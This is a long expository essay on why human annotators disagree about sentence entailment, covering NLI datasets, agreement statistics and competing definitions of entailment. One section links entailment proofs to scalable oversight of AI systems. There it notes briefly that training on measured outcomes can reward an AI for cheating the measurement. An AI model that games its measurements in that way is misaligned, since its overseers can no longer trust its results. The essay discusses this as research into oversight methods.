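# Disagreement and ambiguity in human judgments of whether one sentence entails another

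## Entailment judgments, proofs in ordinary language, and how agreement is measured

Textual entailment holds between two sentences when a reader who accepts the first must also accept the second. Many datasets use a looser definition, in which the reader would normally accept the second. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". Many linguists regard recognizing entailment as a large part of understanding a language, and since the 1990s researchers have collected sentence pairs to test whether programs can do it. These collections rely on people's judgments, and people who read the same pair quite often disagree about whether one sentence follows from the other.

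*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of choosing one of three labels for a *premise*, which is one or more sentences taken as given, and a *hypothesis*, which is a sentence that may or may not follow from it. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" means that the premise rules it out, and "neutral" means that the premise leaves the matter open. A person's decision about a pair is an *entailment judgment*, and a person who labels pairs for a dataset is an *annotator*.

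### How an NLI dataset comes about

Early collections were small. In *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues describe the FraCaS test suite of the mid-1990s, which contains 346 problems that semanticists invented, most of them exercises in logic. The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, which began in 2004, took their premises from real texts, but each of their development and test sets had fewer than a thousand pairs.

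The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) reached that size by paying about 2,500 online workers to write hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs in a field, the instructions gave "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as an example that might be true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. Workers therefore started from a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. The instructions let them use the caption and their knowledge of the world, without limiting what that knowledge could include.

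"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they report the same sinking and are neutral if they report two, but the sentences alone don't show which is the case. Using a caption to tie both sentences to one scene removes most of this ambiguity, though Bowman and colleagues concede that some remains.

For about a tenth of the pairs, some 57,000, four more people then chose a label, making five with the writer's own. Any label with at least three of the five votes became the *gold label*, the one the dataset records as correct. On 2% of these pairs no label got three votes, and the Stanford group left them out of training and testing. After finding that some workers in an early batch had guessed at random, the group let only about thirty trusted people do this additional labeling.

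Bowman and colleagues found that all five labels matched on 58.3% of the pairs. On another 6.8%, the majority label differed from the one the writer had composed the sentence to fit, though some of these cases may have been writers' slips. An individual label matched the gold label 89% of the time. The unanimity figure doesn't show whether the disagreement came from careless annotators or hard pairs. If each annotator slipped at random on 11% of pairs, all five would be right on about 56% of them (0.89 to the fifth power), which is close to the observed 58.3%. Bowman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to both the limits of crowdsourcing and uncertainty inherent in the task.

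A gold label also does not show how the annotators voted. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "An older and younger man smiling", and the hypothesis describes two men smiling and laughing at cats playing on the floor. Four annotators chose neutral and one chose entailment. In another pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Both pairs have the gold label neutral, but their *label distributions*, the percentages of annotators who chose neutral, entailment and contradiction, are 80/20/0 and 60/20/20.

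### Proofs made of entailment steps

An entailment judgment covers one inference. Longer reasoning can be written as an *entailment tree*, a proof in ordinary sentences. The leaves at the bottom are the starting premises, the root at the top is the claim to prove, and the sentences in between are intermediate conclusions. Each conclusion, including the root, should follow from the few sentences directly beneath it, and each such inference is called a *step*.

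Suppose a bakery wants to know whether its delivery van can use a certain bridge. There are two premises:

- The old bridge is closed to heavy vehicles.
- The bakery's van weighs four tonnes.

Step 1 goes from the van's weight to "The van is a heavy vehicle". Step 2 combines that with the closure to reach "The van cannot cross the old bridge".

The proof is easy to read, but two sensible readers could disagree about it for at least four reasons. "Heavy" is vague because it has no sharp limit, and four tonnes is a lot beside a family car but little beside a loaded lorry. "Cannot" is ambiguous between "is forbidden to" and "is unable to", and the closure supports only "is forbidden to". Step 2 assumes, without stating it, that the bakery has no exemption. Finally, a strict reader may reject both steps on such grounds, while a casual reader, who takes the sentences as a neighbour would mean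 them, accepts them.

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues built EntailmentBank, the best-known collection of entailment trees, from grade-school science questions (*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, 2021). It has 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps, or about 3.2 steps per tree. Half of the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest have 17. Three trained students wrote the trees from the leaves up, taking about 20 minutes per tree, and someone other than the writer reviewed every step. In a typical step, the premises are that light reflects when it hits a reflective object and that a mirror is a kind of reflective object, and the conclusion is that light reflects when it hits a mirror.

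Dalvi and colleagues adopted the phrase "a person would typically infer" as their standard of validity. They also asked for trees explicit enough to include everything a young child would need to know. Step 1 of the van proof would not be explicit enough. Its author would have to add a leaf such as "A vehicle that weighs more than three and a half tonnes is a heavy vehicle", which a reader could then dispute.

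*Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (2023) describes a second collection, Everyday Norms: Why Not, whose trees are about everyday situations rather than school science. Rules like the one about mirrors are presumably harder to find for these situations.

*Entailer* (2022), which presents a question-answering system that searches for such trees, notes in a footnote that these proofs lack the guarantees of formal, deductive ones. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) makes the related criticism that each step is just a small NLI problem with the label "entailment", and that the tree doesn't explain why the label is right. If annotators disagree about ordinary NLI pairs, there is no obvious reason to expect them to agree when the pairs are part of a tree.

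### The case for checking step by step

Entailment trees began as a way to explain answers. They have since become relevant to *scalable oversight*, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at the task. A system called the *prover* can write out its reasoning as a proof in ordinary language, and a person called the *checker* can judge the steps. The prover is usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it). The checkers' verdicts make up the *oversight signal*, which developers can use to accept an output, reject it, or train the system further.

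In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) borrow two terms from computer science to describe what a prover and a checker should achieve. *Completeness* means that a helpful prover produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them. *Soundness* means that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, even one from a prover that is trying to mislead. Neither can be expected to hold perfectly in informal subjects, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a checker that accepts correct solutions at a high rate and incorrect ones at a low rate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) let one model solve the problem and train another to rewrite that solution in a form that is easy to check, because training a single model for both purposes had reduced accuracy.

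The basic argument for examining steps is that people sometimes can't check the answer. *The spectrum* (2022), by Ought, a research organisation that worked on automated reasoning, gives the examples of forecasts over decades, public policy, and research on AI safety. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a forecast was good before deciding whether to trust the system that made it. But people often trust a result because they understand how it came about. Ought points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because its deployment followed a well-understood plan. Training a system on measured results can also reward it for improving the measurement by any means, including cheating. Ought thinks there would be less room for this in a system whose parts people understand and judge one by one.

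In mathematics, supervising the steps of a solution has worked better than supervising only the final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of machine-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels. (Neutral here covers steps that are subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful, and is unrelated to the neutral label in NLI.) They trained one scoring model on the step labels and another on final answers alone, then used each to pick the best of many candidate solutions. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. The two training sets differed in size and make-up, but training on steps also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.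 The researchers attribute the gain to more precise feedback, since step labels show where a solution went wrong.

It is much less clear how well step checking would work for proofs in ordinary language, where it is still a proposal. Algebra settles whether 5x = 6x − 14 follows from 5x = 2(3x − 7), but people can disagree about whether one ordinary sentence follows from another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for step supervision comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that open-ended work often lacks reliable labels for its steps. Step supervision is also expensive, because an expert has to evaluate every step of every solution unless a formal verifier can do so (*The Critical Horizon*, 2026). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols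 in production.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why checking an argument in small steps might succeed. People have limited attention, so verifying a long argument in one pass may be too much for them, while a series of small checks requiring the same total effort may be manageable. For example, suppose a conference organiser has to decide whether a schedule has no conflicts, which means it must meet J requirements, and checks one of them at random. A schedule that violates any requirement fails the check with probability at least 1/J, and repeated checks raise the chance of catching it. Whether the small checks beat the single large one depends on how much easier they are. Zhang and colleagues assume values for this, and their simulations involved no human checkers.

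A related proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe the main idea as breaking a hard question into easier ones until each is simple enough for a person to decide.

Both theories assume that the smallest questions have definite answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. Zhang and colleagues allow the checker to make mistakes, but they define a mistake as a departure from a fixed truth and exclude statements with no definite truth value. "The van is a heavy vehicle" may be such a statement. If careful, competent checkers disagree about it, it is a *borderline step*, and neither theory has a value to assign it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show some awareness of this problem. They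 require that an argument survive small changes in the probabilities of its parts, and they say that one should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise subclaims.

One experiment, Ought (2020), is close to the proposal. Someone who had read a whole film review wrote a claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotations. Each judge saw a single step, with quotations chosen to rebut it, and estimated how likely the claim was given the support. The judges worked through 207 steps in 49 trees, with seven or eight judgments per step. They caught some bad arguments, but their estimates for the same step varied widely, far more than the experimenters had expected. The study was small and exploratory, and film criticism is full of irony and figurative language, so the spread may be wider than it would be for, say, a legal argument. But the judges disagreed even though the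 steps were short and the support was in front of them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two people gave the same verdict. Suppose two checkers judge the same 100 steps:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| A rejects | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 6 steps, so raw agreement is 0.86. Both of them usually say yes, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two people who each accepted 87% of steps at random would both accept 0.87 × 0.87 of them and both reject 0.13 × 0.13, so they would agree on about 0.774 of the steps.

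*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The value here is low because, of the 20 steps in the table that at least one checker rejected, both rejected only 6. Rejections matter most for oversight, and the two checkers agree rather badly on them.

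Kappa depends heavily on the mix of items. If the checkers had both accepted 43 steps, both rejected 43 and split on the same 14, raw agreement would still be 0.86, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.72. A competent prover gets most steps right, so one should expect lopsided tables like the first, and should not compare kappas between sets of steps without checking how many bad steps each contains.

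*Krippendorff's alpha*, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement one would get by pairing verdicts at random from the whole pool. In the example D_o is 0.14. The pool holds 174 acceptances and 26 rejections, so two random verdicts differ with probability of about 0.227, and alpha comes out at 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is flexibility. It works for any number of annotators and for items that some of them skipped, and on a scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

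*Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reports raw agreement and alpha for three sets of judgments on proof steps. The paper's own set, which used a detailed rubric, had raw agreement of 0.79 and an alpha of 0.53. Of two older sets with brief instructions, one had raw agreement of 0.70 and an alpha of 0.34, and the other had 0.61 and 0.31. The older sets differ by 0.09 in raw agreement but by only 0.03 in alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

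With more than two annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which applies the same correction to the agreement among all pairs of annotators. For SNLI it is 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. In a pilot by Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues, 46 people answered 15 of the FraCaS problems. They mostly agreed with the official answer where it was yes or no, and their answers also varied most on the neutral problems, where the official answer was "don't know". Some participants answered yes to those problems, possibly because they supplied background knowledge that the problems did not contain.

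Agreement with a gold label is easily confused with agreement between people. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' own verdicts on at least 75% of 30 test questions. If there were only two possible verdicts, two people who each barely passed such a test could disagree with each other on about half the items, provided they never made errors on the same item.

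Kappa and alpha describe a whole set of items, and a set with a kappa of 0.38 may contain a great many steps on which everyone agrees. To find out how divided people are over a single item one can use *entropy*, a measure from information theory. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of annotators who chose each label, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃),

where a label that nobody chose counts as zero. The result is in bits. A unanimous item has an entropy of 0, and an even three-way split has the maximum for three labels, log₂ 3 or about 1.58. A split of 60/30/10 gives 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332, about 1.30 bits, so it is much closer to an even split than to consensus, although it has a clear majority.

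The two SNLI pairs with the gold label neutral have entropies of 0.72 bits (the men and the cats) and 1.37 bits (the woman in costume). These figures are rough, because five annotators choosing among three labels can produce only five possible entropy values, and a four-to-one vote may reflect only one person's mistake. Entropy also does not depend on which labels people chose. An item that 80% label entailment and 20% label neutral has the same 0.72 bits as one that 80% label entailment and 20% label contradiction, though in the second case a fifth of the annotators think the premise rules the hypothesis out.

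## Strict entailment and what a typical reader would infer

Two annotators can understand a premise and a hypothesis in the same way and still choose different labels, because they have different standards for how strongly the premise must support the hypothesis before the hypothesis follows. Such a standard is called a *standard of strictness* here. Researchers have mostly used two, one from logic and one from a competition for computer programs, and the instructions for annotators often mix them.

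### Two definitions

Under the *strict standard*, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true, so even a far-fetched exception defeats the entailment. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) explain in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that words keep their meanings across situations and only the facts vary. "Tom is thin" therefore entails "Tom is not overweight", because there is no situation in which Tom is both thin and overweight. Formal logic recognizes fewer entailments because it lets even the meaning of "thin" vary. In formal logic, "Tom is tall and thin" still entails "Tom is tall", but "Tom is thin" no longer entails "Tom is not overweight".

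The *typical-reader standard* comes from the first Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, in 2005. In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) said that a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". They assumed a reader with an ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge. "Most likely" allows for exceptions, and "typically" and "would infer" make entailment a question about what people usually infer, which one could answer by asking enough of them. The guidelines for the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a later round run by NIST, the US standards agency, still gave this as the standard definition.

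In 2018 Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, went through the possible definitions one by one, looking for counterexamples. Several of their cases come out differently under the two standards:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Strict | Typical reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are Algerians in Paris | There are Algerians in France | no | yes |
| Most of the passengers in the crash survived | Some of the passengers died | no | yes |
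| John entered a million-ticket raffle | John lost the raffle | no | yes |
| Oswego is the capital of New York and is not the capital of New York | El Paso is the capital of Texas | yes | no |
| The axioms of some branch of mathematics | A theorem that takes a hundred steps to prove | yes | no |

The strict standard rejects the Paris, "most" and raffle pairs, because Paris could one day belong to another country, "most" is literally true when everyone survives, and somebody has to win the raffle. It accepts the Oswego pair because the premise contradicts itself, so no situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. It also accepts the theorem, which follows from the axioms, though hardly anyone who reads the axioms would see it. The strict standard isn't just a tougher version of the typical-reader standard, since each accepts pairs that the other rejects.

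### The argument of 2005 and 2006

The challenge soon drew criticism from linguists. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), who were building programs that answer questions from texts, welcomed the idea in *Local Textual Inference* but wanted a clearer account of which inferences belonged in it. They asked what a text's author commits herself to by writing it, assuming she is trustworthy. They distinguished three kinds of inference that come from the language itself and a vaguer fourth kind that comes from knowledge of the world.

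*Entailments* follow from what the author asserts because of what the words mean. "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John". Negation reverses the direction, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John". Programs that only check whether a hypothesis's words appear in the premise will get many such cases wrong.

*Conventional implicatures*, which for Zaenen and her co-authors include presuppositions, are things the author takes for granted while asserting something else. Both "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commit the author to the claim that Bush was right. A slight change in wording can remove such a commitment. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the author to Ames's success, but "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not.

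*Conversational implicatures* depend on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as she knows. A reader concludes from "Some soldiers were killed" that not all of them were, because an author who knew that all had died would have said so. Unlike an entailment, this conclusion can be canceled without contradiction, for example if the author adds that she fears all of them are dead. Similarly, "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that the speaker read it, but she could add that she played tennis instead.

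*World knowledge* includes facts such as the order of the days of the week and the location of Baghdad. Zaenen and her co-authors thought it pointless to exclude these facts, but wanted the organisers to specify more exactly which ones counted.

The linguists accepted a looser standard than strict entailment. In a task that shows the reader a single sentence, they would count the common sort of conversational implicature as valid unless the sentence itself cancels it. They objected to items that fit none of their categories. One premise in the challenge was that hippos "come into conflict with people quite often", and the official answer was that this entails "Hippopotamus attacks human". But an attack is only one kind of conflict. Another official answer was that green cards "becoming more difficult to obtain" entails that they are difficult to obtain now, although a thing can become harder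 to get and still be easy to get. A third treated a kidnapping as fact because a statement said to be from al Qaida had claimed it.

They also found the organisers inconsistent about which background knowledge a reader could use. One item required knowing that BSE, mad cow disease, is short for bovine spongiform encephalopathy and not, say, Bombay Stock Exchange. For another, the reader was apparently not supposed to use the knowledge that "Teen Spirit" is the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

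The hippo item is an error only if the question is what the author is committed to. Someone who reads in a newspaper that hippos often come into conflict with people will normally conclude that hippos attack people, and Dagan and his colleagues' definition requires no more than that. The complaint about inconsistency is harder to answer, because a typical reader might easily know both facts or neither.

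In 2006 Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, answered the linguists by proposing that the standard should be "what a human would be happy to infer from a piece of text", in a passage that Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote. He wanted the judges to be awake, careful and moderately well informed people using their normal background knowledge, not "semanticists or similar academics". Manning wanted the task to serve applications. When a customer complains that his Squeezebox (a music player) regularly skips during playback, a program that handles complaints should conclude that he has set the machine up and can hear music through it. When a text says that Jorma Ollila took the helm of Nokia in 1992, a program that collects facts about companies should conclude that he has been its chief executive. In *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk abstract from the same year, Manning (2006)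 likewise described the task as drawing conclusions from any text as a human would, using whatever common sense is needed.

Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen wrote a reply, and their group's view at the time also appears in *Computing relative polarity for textual inference*, a technical paper on verbs like "manage" and "forget". In it, Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen separated what an author is committed to from "what a reader/hearer may feel entitled to infer". Many people who hear "Ed did not refuse to participate" would conclude that Ed participated, but the speaker could continue, "He was not even eligible". The paper therefore records no inference for "did not refuse" and leaves conversational implicatures for later work. Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen granted that readers who draw such conclusions are often justified, but they worried that a statement can be literally true and very misleading.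 For example, a student asks whether his professor had the time to read his paper, and the professor, who had the time but didn't read it, says yes.

Which side is right depends a good deal on whom a wrong inference harms and how badly. If someone searches for hippo attacks and gets a page about hippos in conflict with people, she loses a few seconds. A lawyer who holds a witness to an inference the witness never committed himself to has a bigger problem. For explaining disagreement, though, the linguists' categories are more useful than Manning's criterion. Awake and careful people may differ over what they're happy to infer, and under Manning's criterion they have nothing further to discuss. With the categories, two people who disagree about the hippos can find out that one is asking what "conflict" means while the other is relying on what he knows about hippos.

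### Implicature and split labels

Conversational implicature produces a kind of split that more care on the annotators' part won't remove. Some annotators read a sentence literally, while others include what a cooperative author would normally convey by it. The resulting labels are:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal reading | Reading with implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some soldiers were killed | Not all of the soldiers were killed | neutral | entailment |
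| Some soldiers were killed | All of the soldiers were killed | neutral | contradiction |
| 30 people were killed in a train accident | 27 people died in the accident | entailment | contradiction |

The last pair adapts an example from the guidelines for the fifth Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge. If thirty people died, then 27 did, so a literal reader accepts the hypothesis. The guidelines treat it as not entailed, presumably, as Korman and colleagues suggest, because people naturally take "27 people died" to mean that only 27 did. Two annotators who understand every word and make no mistakes can therefore give this pair opposite labels.

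One response is to give implied meaning its own label. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) divides entailment into two classes. An *explicit entailment* follows directly from the wording and grammar, for instance through a synonym or a pronoun's referent. An *implied entailment* takes a further mental step, such as reasoning logically, using world knowledge, applying the conventions of conversation, or interpreting a figure of speech. Neutral and contradiction keep their usual definitions. In one example, a cashier asks Alex whether he has brought a bag for his groceries, and Alex curses himself for forgetting and says he needs to buy one. "Alex needs to purchase a bag for his groceries" is explicit, and "The grocery store does not provide free bags" is implied.

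Havaldar and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 premises with four hypotheses each, one per label. They had a language model, Gemini-Pro, rewrite examples from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. They then trained a classifier to tell implied from explicit entailments and ran it on the entailment pairs of older datasets. It classed as implied 9.3% of the pairs in SNLI, 3.7% in MultiNLI (a successor to SNLI that uses several genres of text) and 15.7% in ANLI (a dataset of pairs designed to make existing programs fail). Human annotators agreed with 92% of the classifier's labels, and the kappa between annotators was 0.77.

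The low figures suggest that when researchers ask people to write a sentence that is "definitely" true, people mostly choose a safe answer and restate part of the premise. This affected what models learned from the older datasets. On the new dataset, a model trained on SNLI recognised 94% of the explicit entailments but only half of the implied ones.

A fourth label, "implied", gives literal and cooperative annotators an option they can both choose, but it doesn't correspond to any one standard of strictness. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definitions merge distinctions that philosophers and linguists make. The label covers conclusions that take some logical reasoning but hold without exception, as well as conclusions that the next sentence could cancel. A strict annotator would accept only the first kind as entailed.

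The border between implied and neutral also remains open to dispute. In another of their examples, Teresa asks a colleague on a Friday evening whether she wants to hang out later, and Alicia replies that she could do with a stiff drink. The dataset labels "Alicia hopes to spend time with Teresa later" as implied and "Alicia would benefit from a night out" as neutral. One could make a fair case for swapping the two labels, since Alicia might want to drink alone.

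### What the annotators' instructions mean in logic

The instructions for the large datasets sound strict. SNLI annotators had to write captions that were "definitely" true or "definitely" false. For MultiNLI, an entailed hypothesis was "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true", a contradictory one was "necessarily false or inappropriate", and neutral covered everything else. "Necessarily" fits the strict standard, but "appropriate" is much looser, since a polite answer to a question can be appropriate without being true. SNLI's instructions also allowed annotators to use knowledge of the world. A very strict reader could object to the instructions' example of an entailment, from dogs in a field to animals outdoors, because some sports fields have a roof.

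Despite this, some researchers have taken the wording to mean that the datasets aim at deductive validity. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, asked which kind of validity that would be and wrote out three logical readings of the labels. Let a be the premise and b the hypothesis. The *material conditional* a → b is false only when a is true and b is false. The sign □ means "in every situation under consideration", and ◇ means "in at least one of them".

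| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | a → b | a → ¬b | ¬(a → b) ∧ ¬(a → ¬b) |
| Strict | □(a → b) | □(a → ¬b) | ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b) |
| Existential import | ◇a ∧ □(a → b) | ◇a ∧ □(a → ¬b) | (□¬a ∨ ◇(a ∧ b)) ∧ (□¬a ∨ ◇(a ∧ ¬b)) |

The material reading considers only the actual situation, so it leaves no room for neutral pairs. A pair is neutral only if a → b and a → ¬b are both false. The first is false only when a is true and b is false, and the second only when a and b are both true, so no pair qualifies. If the dogs in the field happen to be chasing a stick, the caption entails that they are chasing a stick, and if they happen not to be, the caption contradicts that claim. Some papers on NLI have nevertheless defined entailment and contradiction with the material conditional and reserved neutral for pairs with "no clear relation", which Blanck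 and colleagues call a crucial oversight.

The strict reading does allow neutral pairs, in which the premise can be true with the hypothesis either true or false. But it has trouble with premises that can't be true, like the one about Oswego. Such a premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, so a pair can have two labels.

The existential-import reading removes this overlap by requiring that the premise be possible. A pair with an impossible premise then comes out as neutral, and every pair has exactly one label. Blanck and colleagues have a good reason for this requirement, since SNLI's premises are captions of photographs and any photographed scene was possible. A person or program that learned the task from SNLI would not have seen a case in which an impossible premise entails everything.

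To find out which reading fits SNLI better, they looked for rules about how labels combine. Let a be "The door is open" and let b be "The door is open and is not open", which is impossible. On both readings, a contradicts b. With b as the premise, the strict reading says that b both contradicts and entails a, because an impossible premise does both, while the existential-import reading makes the pair neutral. The rule "if a contradicts b, then b contradicts a" can therefore fail with existential import, though it always holds on the strict reading. The reverse is true of the rule "if a contradicts b, then b does not entail a".

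Blanck and colleagues tested such rules on a program. They trained a language model on SNLI, with some of the data replaced by pairs in the same style that another model had generated. They then gave it new pairs made by recombining sentences whose labels were already known, and kept the cases in which the program had labelled the original pairs correctly. For each rule this left between 2,400 and 3,100 pairs. The table shows how often the program's label was one that the rule allows:

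| Known labels | New pair | Strict reading predicts | Existential import predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a contradicts b | b, then a | contradiction (79.5%) | not entailment (99.6%) |
| a entails b, b contradicts c | c, then a | contradiction (74.3%) | not entailment (99.9%) |
| a entails b | b, then a | nothing | not contradiction (97.6%) |
| a is neutral to b | b, then a | not contradiction (91.3%) | nothing |
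| a contradicts b, b is neutral to c | c, then a | not entailment (99.5%) | nothing |
| a entails b, b entails c | a, then c | entailment (96.8%) | entailment (96.8%) |

They conclude that existential import is more compatible with what the program learned, while conceding that one can't yet separate the two readings completely.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In the first two rows, the strict reading predicts one label out of three, while existential import only rules one out, which is easier to get right. The readings also differ only when a sentence is impossible, and most sentences that people write about photographs describe something possible. If b is possible, both readings predict that b contradicts a, so the 20% of reversed pairs that the program labeled neutral mostly count against both.

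Blanck and colleagues looked at 50 of these neutral verdicts by hand, and the wording seems to explain many of them. In 25 of the 50, the reversed pair had "the man" or something similar in the premise and "a man" in the hypothesis. That makes it natural to think of two different men, who can do incompatible things. The experiment also involved no human annotators, so it shows at most which regularities a program picks up from human labels.

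Blanck and colleagues leave open which situations □ ranges over. They suggest including only situations similar enough to the real world, because annotators may use what they know about it. If every situation considered has today's borders, then "There are Algerians in Paris" strictly entails "There are Algerians in France", and the gap between the strict and typical-reader standards narrows. But someone still has to decide how similar is enough. Two annotators could both accept the formula □(a → b) and still disagree about the dogs, because one considers fields with roofs and the other doesn't.

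People trained in logic and semantics also disagree about such cases. Two of the three researchers independently labelled 100 of the generated and recombined pairs, and they differed on 14. For the premise that some people are singing in a Christmas program and the hypothesis that people are performing on stage, one chose entailment and the other neutral, and they agreed on neutral after discussion. When their final labels differed from the expected ones, the cause was nearly always the exact sense of a word or how plausible the hypothesis had to be.

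All three logical readings make entailment *transitive*, which means that if a entails b and b entails c, then a entails c. Korman and colleagues argue that entailment in the everyday sense is not transitive. In a long mathematical proof where each line follows obviously from the line before, a typical reader would accept every step, but she couldn't infer the theorem from the axioms if she saw only those two. EntailmentBank's annotators had to write steps that "a person would typically infer", which is a version of the typical-reader standard. One of their trees may therefore contain only acceptable steps even though its root doesn't follow from its leaves by the same standard.

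### Whether the majority can be wrong

Arkoudas and Batzoglou have a more basic objection to the typical-reader standard. A gold label records only what most annotators think follows from the premise, which the two researchers call "entailment by democracy". They say this standard gives no basis for calling an inference correct or incorrect, though they accept it as a way to study how people use language. Psychologists have documented many reasoning errors that most people make, including experts. A program could therefore score well on an NLI dataset by copying people's mistakes.

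Suppose the premise is that a disease affects one person in 10,000, that a test for it is right 95% of the time for sick and healthy people alike, and that doctors picked Ana at random for the test and she tested positive. The hypothesis is that Ana has the disease. Many people would infer that she most likely does, because they neglect how rare the disease is. Among 10,000 people, about one is ill and will probably test positive, but about 500 healthy people will test positive too. Ana's chance of being ill is about one in 500. If most readers make this mistake, the premise entails the hypothesis under the definition of Dagan and his colleagues, although the hypothesis is almost certainly false.

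Captions about dogs and umbrellas rarely involve this sort of reasoning, so the objection probably matters little for SNLI. It matters more for texts about medicine, statistics or law.

The best reply to this objection comes from a definition that Korman and colleagues had already proposed for other reasons. They noticed that readers fail to draw many good inferences. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles does not suffer from ablutophobia, the extreme fear of bathing, but hardly anyone would think of that while reading. They therefore replaced "would infer" with "would be justified in inferring". They also dropped "most likely" because, in the raffle example, a reader would be justified in inferring that John *probably* lost, but not that he lost. Their final definition is that T entails H if a typical human reader of T would be justified in inferring what H expresses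 from what T expresses.

This definition is normative, so the majority can be wrong. Readers who conclude that Ana is ill aren't justified, however many there are. Majority verdicts can still be good evidence of whether an inference is justified, just as the answer most people get is good evidence of the correct sum.

But Korman and colleagues explain "justified" only as reasonable given what the person knows, which doesn't settle the hard cases. It doesn't explain why it would be unreasonable to infer that John lost, when the chance of a mistake is one in a million, but reasonable to infer that some passengers died from the statement that most survived. The writer of the statement may not have known what happened to the rest. Korman and colleagues would say that a competent writer would then have mentioned this. That is sensible, but it requires the reader to trust the writer's competence,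 and some annotators will trust it less than others.

The objection is also weaker when the question is what words convey. If nearly all competent speakers take "I had the time to read your paper" to suggest that the speaker read it, then it does suggest that, and no expert could show that they are mistaken. The majority's judgment is therefore close to being the standard of correctness for such questions, though not for questions of probability or logic. A gold label doesn't show which kind of question the annotators were answering, and for many pairs they had to answer both.

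The majority's judgment can depend on who is asked. Korman and colleagues discuss the inference from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" to "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green". Chemists are justified in drawing it because they know that the name and the formula stand for the same compound, but most other people are not. Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment is relative to a group of readers, so the pair is an entailment for chemists but not for the general public. If five annotators labeled the pair, its gold label would depend on how many of them had studied chemistry.

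## Annotator error and legitimate disagreement

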